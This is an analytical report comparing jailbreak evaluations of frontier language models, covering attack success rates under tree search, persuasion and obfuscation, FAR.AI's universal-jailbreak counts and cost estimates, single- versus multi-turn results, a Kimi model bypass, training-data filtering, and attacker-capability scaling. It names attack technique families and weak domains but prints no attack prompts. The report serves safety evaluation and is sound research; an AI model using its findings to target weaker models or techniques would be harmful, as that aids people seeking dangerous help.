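All three models faced tree search and persuasion on every request, so the combined row is the best basis for comparing them. It covers 15,652 attacks per model, and the 95% intervals extend less than half a percentage point either side of each rate, so sampling error can't explain the differences. Iterative refinement covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so its rates are less comparable.

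The safety gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 depended on the attack. Against Fable 5, the number of successes was 41% lower under tree search, 79% lower under static obfuscation and 86% lower under persuasion. A tester who used only static obfuscation would have found almost no failures in either model. Its six disguises together succeeded on at most 1% of the requests against Opus 4.8.

Persuasion accounts for about two thirds of the increase in successful attacks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Its successes rose from 33 to 597, while those of tree search rose from 393 to 685. Persuasion doesn't adapt to the target, yet it worked almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. Franco's conclusion that adaptive attacks are the main remaining danger therefore fits the two older models better than Fable 5.1. A fixed evaluation with well-written persuasive prompts might have revealed Fable 5.1's weakness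 to persuasion.

The combined figures are averages over the two attacks. Based on Franco's counts, at least one of the two attacks succeeded on between 8.8% and 16.4% of requests for Fable 5.1, between 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, and between 5.0% and 5.4% for Fable 5.

### Different weaknesses in each model

Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests. Attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time on phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of the time on exploit development, where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1's worst subject was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, followed by white-collar crime at 31.7%. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate in nine of the ten broad categories, but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

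In the remaining category, child safety, the combined total of harmful answers barely changed, from 77 for Fable 5 to 75 for Fable 5.1. Tree search obtained 76 from Fable 5 and 41 from Fable 5.1, a fall that Franco takes as evidence that targeted repairs work. But persuasion obtained one from Fable 5 and 34 from Fable 5.1, so the new model was hardly any safer against someone who could use both methods.

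Some of the requests may not break Anthropic's rules. The category that contains psychological manipulation also covers medical, legal and financial advice, which Claude models are often allowed to give. This category accounted for about 24% of the confirmed jailbreaks for each Fable model and 13% for Opus 4.8. The judges would not have counted plainly harmless answers as jailbreaks, but they applied a general standard of harm rather than Anthropic's policy.

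The ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate with a threshold of one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 had the highest with a threshold of three or more. When Franco required all five votes, the rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

These success rates are shares of deliberate attacks, so estimating the number of harmful answers per day requires knowing how many attacks there are. Franco warns that with millions of interactions per day, success rates like these would produce "a steady, reproducible stream of harmful outputs", but that would follow only if people attacked the models at that scale.

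### Leaving out empty replies

Fable 5 often returned nothing at all. In the tree-search and persuasion attacks combined, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply 91.0% of the time, Fable 5.1 76.4% and Fable 5 only 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates for only those attacks that drew a reply. If *r* is the share of attacks that drew a reply and *c* is the success rate among them, then

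ASR = r · c.

The values of *r* below follow from the two success rates:

| Attack and model | Drew a reply (*r*) | Success rate among replies (*c*) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 | 84% | 10.13% | 8.52% |
| Tree search, Fable 5 | 52% | 9.74% | 5.02% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 73% | 12.07% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, Opus 4.8 | 98% | 3.07% | 3.00% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 61% | 0.69% | 0.42% |
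| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 80% | 9.50% | 7.63% |

Under tree search, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears when empty replies are excluded. Franco concludes that refusing more often is different from being harder to break, and that Fable 5 mostly refused more often. Under persuasion, the models remain far apart, with Fable 5.1 failing about 14 times as often as Fable 5 when it replied. Franco treats this as a real loss of robustness.

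The distinction is useful, but the calculation doesn't quite measure it. A written refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a non-empty reply, so it stays in the denominator, and only empty replies are excluded. Suppose two models face the same 100 attacks, give the same five harmful answers and decline the other 95. The first writes out all its refusals, while the second writes 45 and returns nothing in the other 50 cases. Both have an ASR of 5%, but the rates among non-empty replies are 5% and 10%. The second model looks twice as easy to break, although an attacker gets the same five harmful answers from both.

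An empty reply stops someone seeking harmful help as much as a written refusal does, so the ordinary ASR is the right measure of what these attacks achieved. Excluding empty replies makes more sense if they come from a separate filter and the question is how the model behaves once an attack gets past it. Even then, the attacks that drew a reply may differ between models. The 9.74% figure overstates Fable 5's weakness if the filter stopped mostly attacks that would have failed anyway, and understates it if the filter stopped mostly attacks that would have worked. Comparing only requests to which both models replied would help, though the attacker would still have worded them differently for each model.

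A rough calculation shows how much each of Franco's conclusions depends on the cases where Fable 5 didn't reply. If it had always replied, attacks would have had to succeed in about 7% of those cases for it to match Opus 4.8 under tree search. They succeeded in 9.74% of the cases where it did reply, so the missing replies could plausibly account for the whole gap. For it to match Fable 5.1 under persuasion, attacks would have had to succeed in about 19% of the cases without replies, compared with 0.69% of the cases with replies. That seems very unlikely, so the missing replies probably don't explain the persuasion result.

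The study doesn't establish why the replies were empty. One possible cause is Fable 5's classifiers, which screen for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. By default, when a request sent through the programming interface (API) triggers them, it is blocked and a reason code is returned (Anthropic, 2026). A testing program could record that as an empty reply. But only about 9% of Franco's requests concerned cybersecurity, so the classifiers would have had to block requests on many other subjects to explain most of the empty replies.

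It is also unclear whether Franco meant to test the classifiers. The study lists as a limitation that it did not model production safeguards such as output filters, but its conclusion describes the models as "evaluated here in hardened configurations". Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's classifiers to block fewer harmless requests, so if the classifiers were active, that change may explain part of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

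The campaign had no harmless requests, so it can't show how Fable 5's silence would affect legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic estimated that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. That is far below the 44% of Franco's attacks that got no reply, as it should be, because most sessions aren't attacks.

### The new attacker in the Fable 5.1 round

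Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 some months later. In between, the attacker model changed from a version of Qwen3-32B to a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, because the old one was no longer the strongest available. Fable 5.1 may have done worse partly because it faced a better attacker.

Franco acknowledges this but gives several reasons to think that the attacker doesn't explain everything. One is that a stronger attacker should help about equally with every kind of attack, yet persuasion succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1, while the tree-search gap among replies was supposedly "exactly zero". But the study's own results show tree-search rates of 9.74% and 12.07% among replies. The assumption that a stronger attacker helps equally is also doubtful. Writing quality matters a great deal in persuasion because the attacker gets one message and no feedback,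 while a weaker writer can compensate in tree search by trying again.

Franco also points out that tree search found fewer child-safety failures in Fable 5.1, and that a stronger attacker can't make its target safer. That is good evidence that the target changed, but it doesn't show how much the attacker contributed elsewhere. The two attackers come from the same family and are of similar size, but this is only slightly reassuring, since newer models often do better than older ones of the same size.

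The model that scored replies during the tree search also changed. Franco used Qwen3.7 Max in the first round, but for Fable 5.1 the attacker scored its own results. The panel later confirmed 59.9% of the flagged tree-search successes against Fable 5, compared with 93.8% of those against Fable 5.1. The scorer also determines when an attack can stop, so if the first scorer was too lenient, it may have ended some searches at a harmless answer when another try would have worked.

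By this count, about 260 searches against Fable 5 ended with an answer that the panel rejected. In the extreme case, where all of them would have succeeded if continued, Fable 5's tree-search rate would have been 8.4%, almost the same as Fable 5.1's 8.75%. The new scorer may also have missed real successes, which would lower Fable 5.1's rate, so the change of scorer could have either widened or narrowed the gap between the models. The tree-search results are therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5.

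The persuasion result is better evidence because the scorer stayed the same and the gap is much larger. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the gap comes from the attacker. Franco has not done this and defends only the direction of the change.

The results are somewhat uncertain because nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small sample of the persuasion attacks judged successful against Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. Most of these then supplied the harmful material anyway, so the judges were right to count them as successes.

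### Anthropic's own tests

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), are two products built on the same model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 gave more undesirable answers than Fable 5, at least without the instructions it receives on Anthropic's website.

In the single-message test, Anthropic sends each model plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measures how often the reply is harmless. A second set of sensitive but harmless requests measures over-refusal. Anthropic runs both sets through the API without a system prompt (the instructions a product adds to every conversation), and again with the system prompt from its consumer site, claude.ai. The failure rates below are 100% minus the published rates of harmless replies.

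| Model | Failures on harmful requests, API | Failures on harmful requests, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, failures on harmful requests rose by 74% on the API but did not change noticeably on claude.ai, so a single percentage change for this release would need to specify the product. The extra failures on the API came with almost no reduction in over-refusal, because Fable 5 already refused only about one in 10,000 harmless requests there.

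Anthropic attributes most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. For example, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Under its strict grading, Anthropic counted many such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use. Franco found a similar pattern in answers to persuasion attacks, though the material that followed the refusals was more clearly harmful.

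The two sets of rates can't be compared directly. Fable 5 failed on 3.06% of Anthropic's plain requests but only 2.72% of Franco's attacks, even though attacks should raise the failure rate. Anthropic's stricter grading probably explains part of this. Another likely reason is that Anthropic tested without the extra safeguards it uses in production, which may have been active during Franco's attacks.

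In the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a profile of a user with a harmful aim, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The tested model passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout. These tests are closer to an adaptive attack than the single-message test is, although the experts set the tactics in advance.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's overall results as comparable to those of Mythos 5, but Fable 5.1 did worse on biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. On the API, it handled 73% of conversations about biological weapons appropriately, compared with 94% for Fable 5. On claude.ai, the figures were 89% and 92%. For child safety, the API figures were 84% and 88%, a difference within the margin of error, which fits the nearly unchanged combined total in Franco's campaign. Anthropic reports that its production safeguards reduced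 the regressions on the API.

Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the new model was somewhat more susceptible to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. This is the best support for Franco's persuasion result because it comes from different testers and does not depend on the new Qwen attacker. But Anthropic calls the change modest, while Franco's success rate rose about 18-fold, so Franco's figure may overstate the size of the change.

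The sources agree less on the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, where Franco found 53% fewer successful attacks. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the two models' handling of harmful requests as similar to that of earlier models. The September tables leave out Opus 4.8, so they can't be used to check the change directly. The closest substitute is Opus 5, which Anthropic described as behaving in line with Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests.

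If the classifiers caused many of Fable 5's missing replies, the two findings are easier to reconcile. Anthropic would have measured a model that had changed little, while Franco would have measured one with a new filter in front of it. The tree-search results fit this explanation, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed at almost the same rate when they replied. The persuasion results fit less well, because Fable 5 still failed less than a quarter as often as Opus 4.8 when it replied. The model itself had probably improved against that kind of attack.

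Both sets of tests left out some of claude.ai's protections. Anthropic included the website's system prompt but not the additional production safeguards, while Franco attacked through an outside gateway to the API and reports no such system prompt. The 8.19% success rate against Fable 5.1 is therefore most relevant to developers who build on the API without adding protections. For claude.ai, Anthropic's tests suggest that the system prompt would prevent many of the failures, but Franco's attacks might get around it.

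Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Like Fable 5.1, it is the same model that Anthropic sells as Mythos, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards added. Franco's campaign doesn't include Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether the newer model resists persuasion better.

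## The cost of a jailbreak across frontier models

Franco's campaign covered three models from one developer. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks against leading models from four developers and estimated the cost of breaking each one. Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that this comparison can show that a model has improved, but not that it is secure. The comparison also matters little to an attacker, who can choose whichever model is easiest to break.

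FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives these counts:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 |
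| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Two weeks earlier, FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so its test could not show any improvement in their successors. However, Franco's attacks succeeded about half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8.

### How the search worked

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include role-play, appeals to false authority, and encodings that disguise a request. Each attack, which FAR.AI calls a *variant*, combines one of 23 core techniques with a selection of the others. More than 100 million combinations are possible.

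For the random search, a program picked 1,000 variants, spread evenly over the 23 core techniques. For the expert-guided search, one experienced attacker chose 500, also spread evenly, using the additions that tend to work in practice. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat for so many variants. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

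The 360 harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were for specific technical information with no obvious legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were less technical but openly harmful.

Running every variant on every request would have taken more than two million attempts across the four models, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each variant on eight requests in each domain. If the variant worked on at least four, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72 requests in the domain. A variant counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72. The early stages probably eliminated few good attacks, since a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

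A bigger worry is that the judges may have missed successful jailbreaks. Three automated judges had to agree before an answer counted as a success. If they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, as they did in FAR.AI's check against human labels, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to qualify. In biology the judges missed a third, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and usually fall short. The judges may miss fewer successes from the strongest attacks, because those attacks may draw fuller and clearer answers. FAR.AI accepts that it may have undercounted, but argues that the errors don't change how the models compare.

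Some direct evidence suggests that the judges didn't miss many successful jailbreaks of the better-defended models. People read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks.

### What zero successes in 1,000 can rule out

If a share *q* of all the variants were universal against a model, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none of them is

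(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If 1% of the variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 1,000 would be about 0.004%. At 0.3% the chance is 5%, and at 0.1% it is 37%. Finding none in 1,000 makes it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of the variants are universal. The shares for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 6.3% and 1.8%, so luck can't explain the difference between the two pairs of models. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the random search is consistent with anywhere from zero to a few hundred thousand universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in the whole collection.

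The expert-guided search probably narrows this range. Expert guidance multiplied the share of universal variants by about 12 for Grok 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it also raised the share at least twelvefold for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no universal variants in either search would lower the limit from 0.3% to about 0.04%, or 40,000 variants. That is a big assumption, since the expert's favourite techniques may be the ones the better-defended models already block.

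Neither limit applies to attacks outside the collection. Adaptive attackers have broken many defences that did well against known attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Franco's confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 included many on misinformation, which FAR.AI didn't test.

The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal also matters. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests about explosives doesn't count, and neither does one that works on a single request, though an attacker may want only one answer.

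The two zeros may also have different causes. When FAR.AI sent its 360 requests to Fable 5 with no jailbreak, a filter blocked all of them before the model generated anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most requests about biology and hacking, but at most 3% of those about chemical weapons. Fable 5's zero is therefore probably due in large part to its filters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's seems to depend more on the model itself in some domains. The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

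### Putting a price on it

FAR.AI's simplest cost measure is the amount it spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. In the random search, this was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For hacking alone, Grok's figure was $24. The technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreaks for Grok in biology. The launch post therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked "across every domain".

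An average of this kind treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries, and it doesn't show what someone would pay to find just one. FAR.AI therefore also modelled an attacker who tries variants in random order and stops at the first reliable one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × variants tried × attempts per variant.

The attacker tests each variant on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and tests the survivors on 95 more, for a total of 103. This is enough to distinguish a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% from one with 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and a 20% risk of rejecting the better one. If 5% of variants survive the first test, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13, attempts per variant instead of 103. If the successful variants closely resemble each other, the attacker needs more attempts for each separate weakness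 found.

| Model | Modelled cost by domain, except biology | Cost without the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Hacking is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average but its most expensive in the first column. The order of the four models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, but the dollar amounts changed a lot.

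The $14,200 figure is a minimum, unlike the rest. With no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI substitutes 3, roughly the highest expected number of successes compatible with finding none. A larger search that also found nothing would therefore give a higher minimum price for the same model. Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 have the same minimum in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, but that doesn't mean they are equally secure there.

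The cost of a jailbreak also depends on what the developer charges for using the model. If a company halved its prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model would halve too, even if its defences stayed the same. FAR.AI acknowledges that its estimates assume an attacker who already has its tools. They also leave out the attacker's time and the risk that the provider closes the attacker's account. On the other hand, someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or post it online, so the cost per harmful answer may be far below the cost of the search.

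Measuring the effort needed to jailbreak a model can show progress that a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would miss. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, measures that effort in hours of work. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a 42-fold increase, but the institute still broke every system it tested. A casual attacker might give up well before then, while a determined group would probably continue.

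### Whether weak tests predict strong ones

In its weakest test, FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted a request as answered if any reply was harmful. Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each (0.3%), and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Although GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini tied on this test, the expert-guided search found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

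The random search was a better guide to the expert-guided one. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI calculated the average ASR in each of the five domains under both methods, which gives ten pairs of model and domain. It then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The result was 0.93, so the places where random attacks did best were nearly the same as the places where the expert's did best. FAR.AI concludes that expert guidance made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

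Ranks can carry over like this even when the rates themselves change completely. Suppose, for example, that every attack has a strength *a*, every model has a resistance *r*, and the probability of success *p* follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − r.

These are the success rates for three invented models as the attack's strength rises by 3 and then by another 3:

| Model | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
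|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 83% | 99% |
| B | 5% | 51% | 96% |
| C | 1% | 17% | 80% |

The models rank in the same order under all three attacks. But if C is B's successor, its developer could correctly report an 80% reduction in successful attacks using the weak attack, 67% using the strong one or only 16% using the very strong one. If real models behave roughly like this, a weak test can show which of two models is safer while greatly exaggerating the difference.

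It is uncertain whether they do, because the 0.93 correlation comes from only two models. Its 95% range would be about 0.72 to 0.98 if the ten pairs were independent, but the domains within each model share much of the same training and many of the same safeguards. A general difference between the models could also produce much of the correlation. If Grok did worse than Gemini in every domain under both methods, and the order of the domains within each model was random, the expected correlation would still be 0.76.

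Both searches also used the same requests, judges and 67 techniques, so it isn't surprising that they found similar weak spots. The calculation leaves out Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show whether a weak test would put those two in the right order.

The Grok results show that an improvement in one domain may not extend to others. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, which on its own would suggest a clear improvement. But in the other four domains it found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more, and the random search found more overall.

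The fall from ten to zero could also overstate the gain in biology itself. A jailbreak that worked on 56 of the 72 requests against Grok 4.3 and 52 against Grok 4.5 would be counted for the first model but not the second, though an attacker would hardly notice the difference.

### Single messages and conversations

Rankings carry over less well when the harder test is of a different kind. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. They tested each model with 2,006 single messages and about 470 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. They left out the filters and instructions that a finished product might add.

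For nine of the 15 models, the report gives enough figures to compare the two tests:

| Model | ASR, single messages | ASR, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
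| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-5.4 nine times as often in conversations as in single messages, but they succeeded much less often in conversations against all three Amazon models. One of these, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest conversation rate of all 15 models, yet a company that shortlisted models by their single-message results would have dropped it because more than a third of the single messages worked against it.

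Across these nine models, the rank correlation between the two tests is only 0.40. This understates the overall agreement between the rankings, because the nine include all eight models whose rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Without the three Amazon models, the correlation among the remaining six is 0.89, close to FAR.AI's figure. The single-message test was a reasonable guide to the order of most of these models but a very bad one for the Amazon models, and a buyer who had only its results couldn't have known which family would be the exception.

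Conley and Chang describe the results mainly as evidence that models give way under repeated pressure, but the two tests also used different requests. The single messages included many attempts to obtain profanity, hate speech and specialised advice, and the researchers deliberately favoured prompts that tend to succeed. If the Amazon models often comply with requests for profanity but refuse those involving violence, for instance, the choice of requests could explain much of the pattern in their results. A better experiment would give each model the same requests in both tests. Cisco also took the verdicts on each answer from an earlier stage of its own testing and gives no error rates for them.

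The two Grok rows are the cleanest comparison because the model and test are the same and only the reasoning mode differs. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate in conversations, from 88.30% to 43.47%, and cut it by less than a third for single messages. As with Fable 5.1's results on the API and on claude.ai, a percentage for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would mean little unless the setting were reported with it.

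### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The gap between an easy test and a harder one is even larger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% after one fixed change to the input. The change worked in every threat domain they tested.

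Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate of 0.3% on direct requests is about as low as GPT-5.6 Sol's on FAR.AI's plain requests, though the two rates were counted differently. If Moonshot had reported only its results on direct requests, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have looked like one of the safest models.

The same change works on almost any request, so people with no skill in attacking models can reuse it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports the same problem in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A company that runs a closed model can add a filter once it learns of such a weakness. Moonshot can do that for its own service, but it can't fix copies of the model people have already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

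### Refusal and missing capability

As a second precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its new Kimi model's training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing a model that would make freely available hacking tools more powerful.

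The two precautions affect different parts of the risk. Write *c* for the chance that a model tries to help with a harmful task, and *k* for the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance that the attacker gets help that works is then

c · k.

Refusal training lowers *c*, but a jailbreak can raise it back to nearly 1. A jailbreak doesn't reverse the reduction in *k* from removing data, because no prompt can extract information the model doesn't have.

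On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the data removal. The FAR.AI and Moonshot figures don't apply to exactly the same tasks, but if they did, the chance of useful help would be about 0.2% for a direct request and 81% after the change to the input, or 90% without the data removal. On these figures, refusals block nearly all useful help until someone bypasses them, after which the data removal reduces it only modestly.

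The model became much better at hacking despite the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 33.3% for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 percentage points, and removing the data reduced that rise by about a sixth. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so a would-be hacker could use that instead.

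Government tests suggest that considerable capability remains. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It completed one of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. That is far too few attempts to show which model is better, but the results make it unlikely that the newer Kimi model has lost most of its hacking ability.

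In the same tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no tasks, even without a jailbreak. Its 0.3% compliance rate therefore seems to apply to openly harmful requests, not to hacking in general. The model may have treated the tasks as legitimate security testing, which often involves the same steps as a real attack.

Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove. A model that can read a large program and find bugs already has much of what it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot wanted to keep its model's coding ability. Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts and procedures, which a developer can leave out with less damage to the model's other abilities.

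O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text, more than ten times what models could withstand with earlier safeguards added after the main training. The filtering did no noticeable harm to unrelated abilities.

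Refusal training usually holds up much less well on open models, where a short round of fine-tuning can remove the refusals. The filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool, however. Filtering also withholds a skill from every user, whereas a model that has the skill can refuse a stranger and still help a vetted security team.

The fine-tuning that these models resisted also took little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it required about 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern AI chip can perform in less than a day. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text would be harder for most attackers than paying for the chip.

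It isn't clear how far the result extends to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters and had a different subject removed. Fine-tuning a model of that size costs far more. But anyone restoring its hacking skills would have much less to put back, since on Moonshot's test it already solves about nine tenths of the tasks that the unfiltered version can.

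## Attacker and target models of rising capability

The copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded will never change, but the models that attackers can use against them will keep improving. Hosted models can get new safeguards, but they too will face attacker models that didn't exist when their developers tested them. Whether a measured reduction in harmful compliance lasts depends on how much attackers gain from general progress in AI, and on whether their targets gain as much. The main studies of this all used targets from 2025 or earlier, so the evidence on 2026 models is mostly indirect.

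### A stronger attacker against an unchanged target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, set language models to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attacks imitated human *red-teamers*, people who attack a system in order to test it. As a measure of capability, the researchers used accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects ranging from physics to law. With *a* for the attacker's accuracy and *t* for the target's, the capability gap is

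δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

The gap is zero if the two models score the same and negative if the target scores higher. For each target, they fitted an S-shaped curve,

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(kδ + b))),

where *b* sets the success rate at equal capability and *k* sets how quickly it rises as the attacker improves.

More capable models were better attackers, and success rates dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Against the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted curve gives an attack success rate of about 24% for the similarly small Mistral-7B and about 69% for the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B.

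That change of attacker multiplies the odds of success by about seven, from 0.24/0.76 to 0.69/0.31. Suppose it did the same to the invented models from the start of this report, one of which complied with 10% of harmful requests and its successor with 2%:

| | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 44% |
| New model | 2% | 13% |

The new model still fails less often than the old one, and the relative reduction shrinks only from 80% to 71%. But the new model now fails more often than the old model did when the developer measured the improvement.

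If attacker and target both improve by the same amount on this scale, the gap stays the same and so does the predicted ASR. For example, on an invented curve with *k* = 2 and *b* = −1, the ASR is 27% when attacker and target both score 50% on the exam. If the target's successor scores 70%, the ASR falls to 6% against the same attacker, but it returns to 27% if the attacker also improves to 70%. A developer who tests each new model with last year's attacker may therefore record a large reduction that lasts only until attackers upgrade. Franco's change of attacker before testing Fable 5.1 could have made the new model look worse than it was.

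The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. Each curve describes one target with a fixed exam score, so only the attacker's capability varies along it. Seeing the effect of a more capable target requires comparing different models, which also differ in their safety training.

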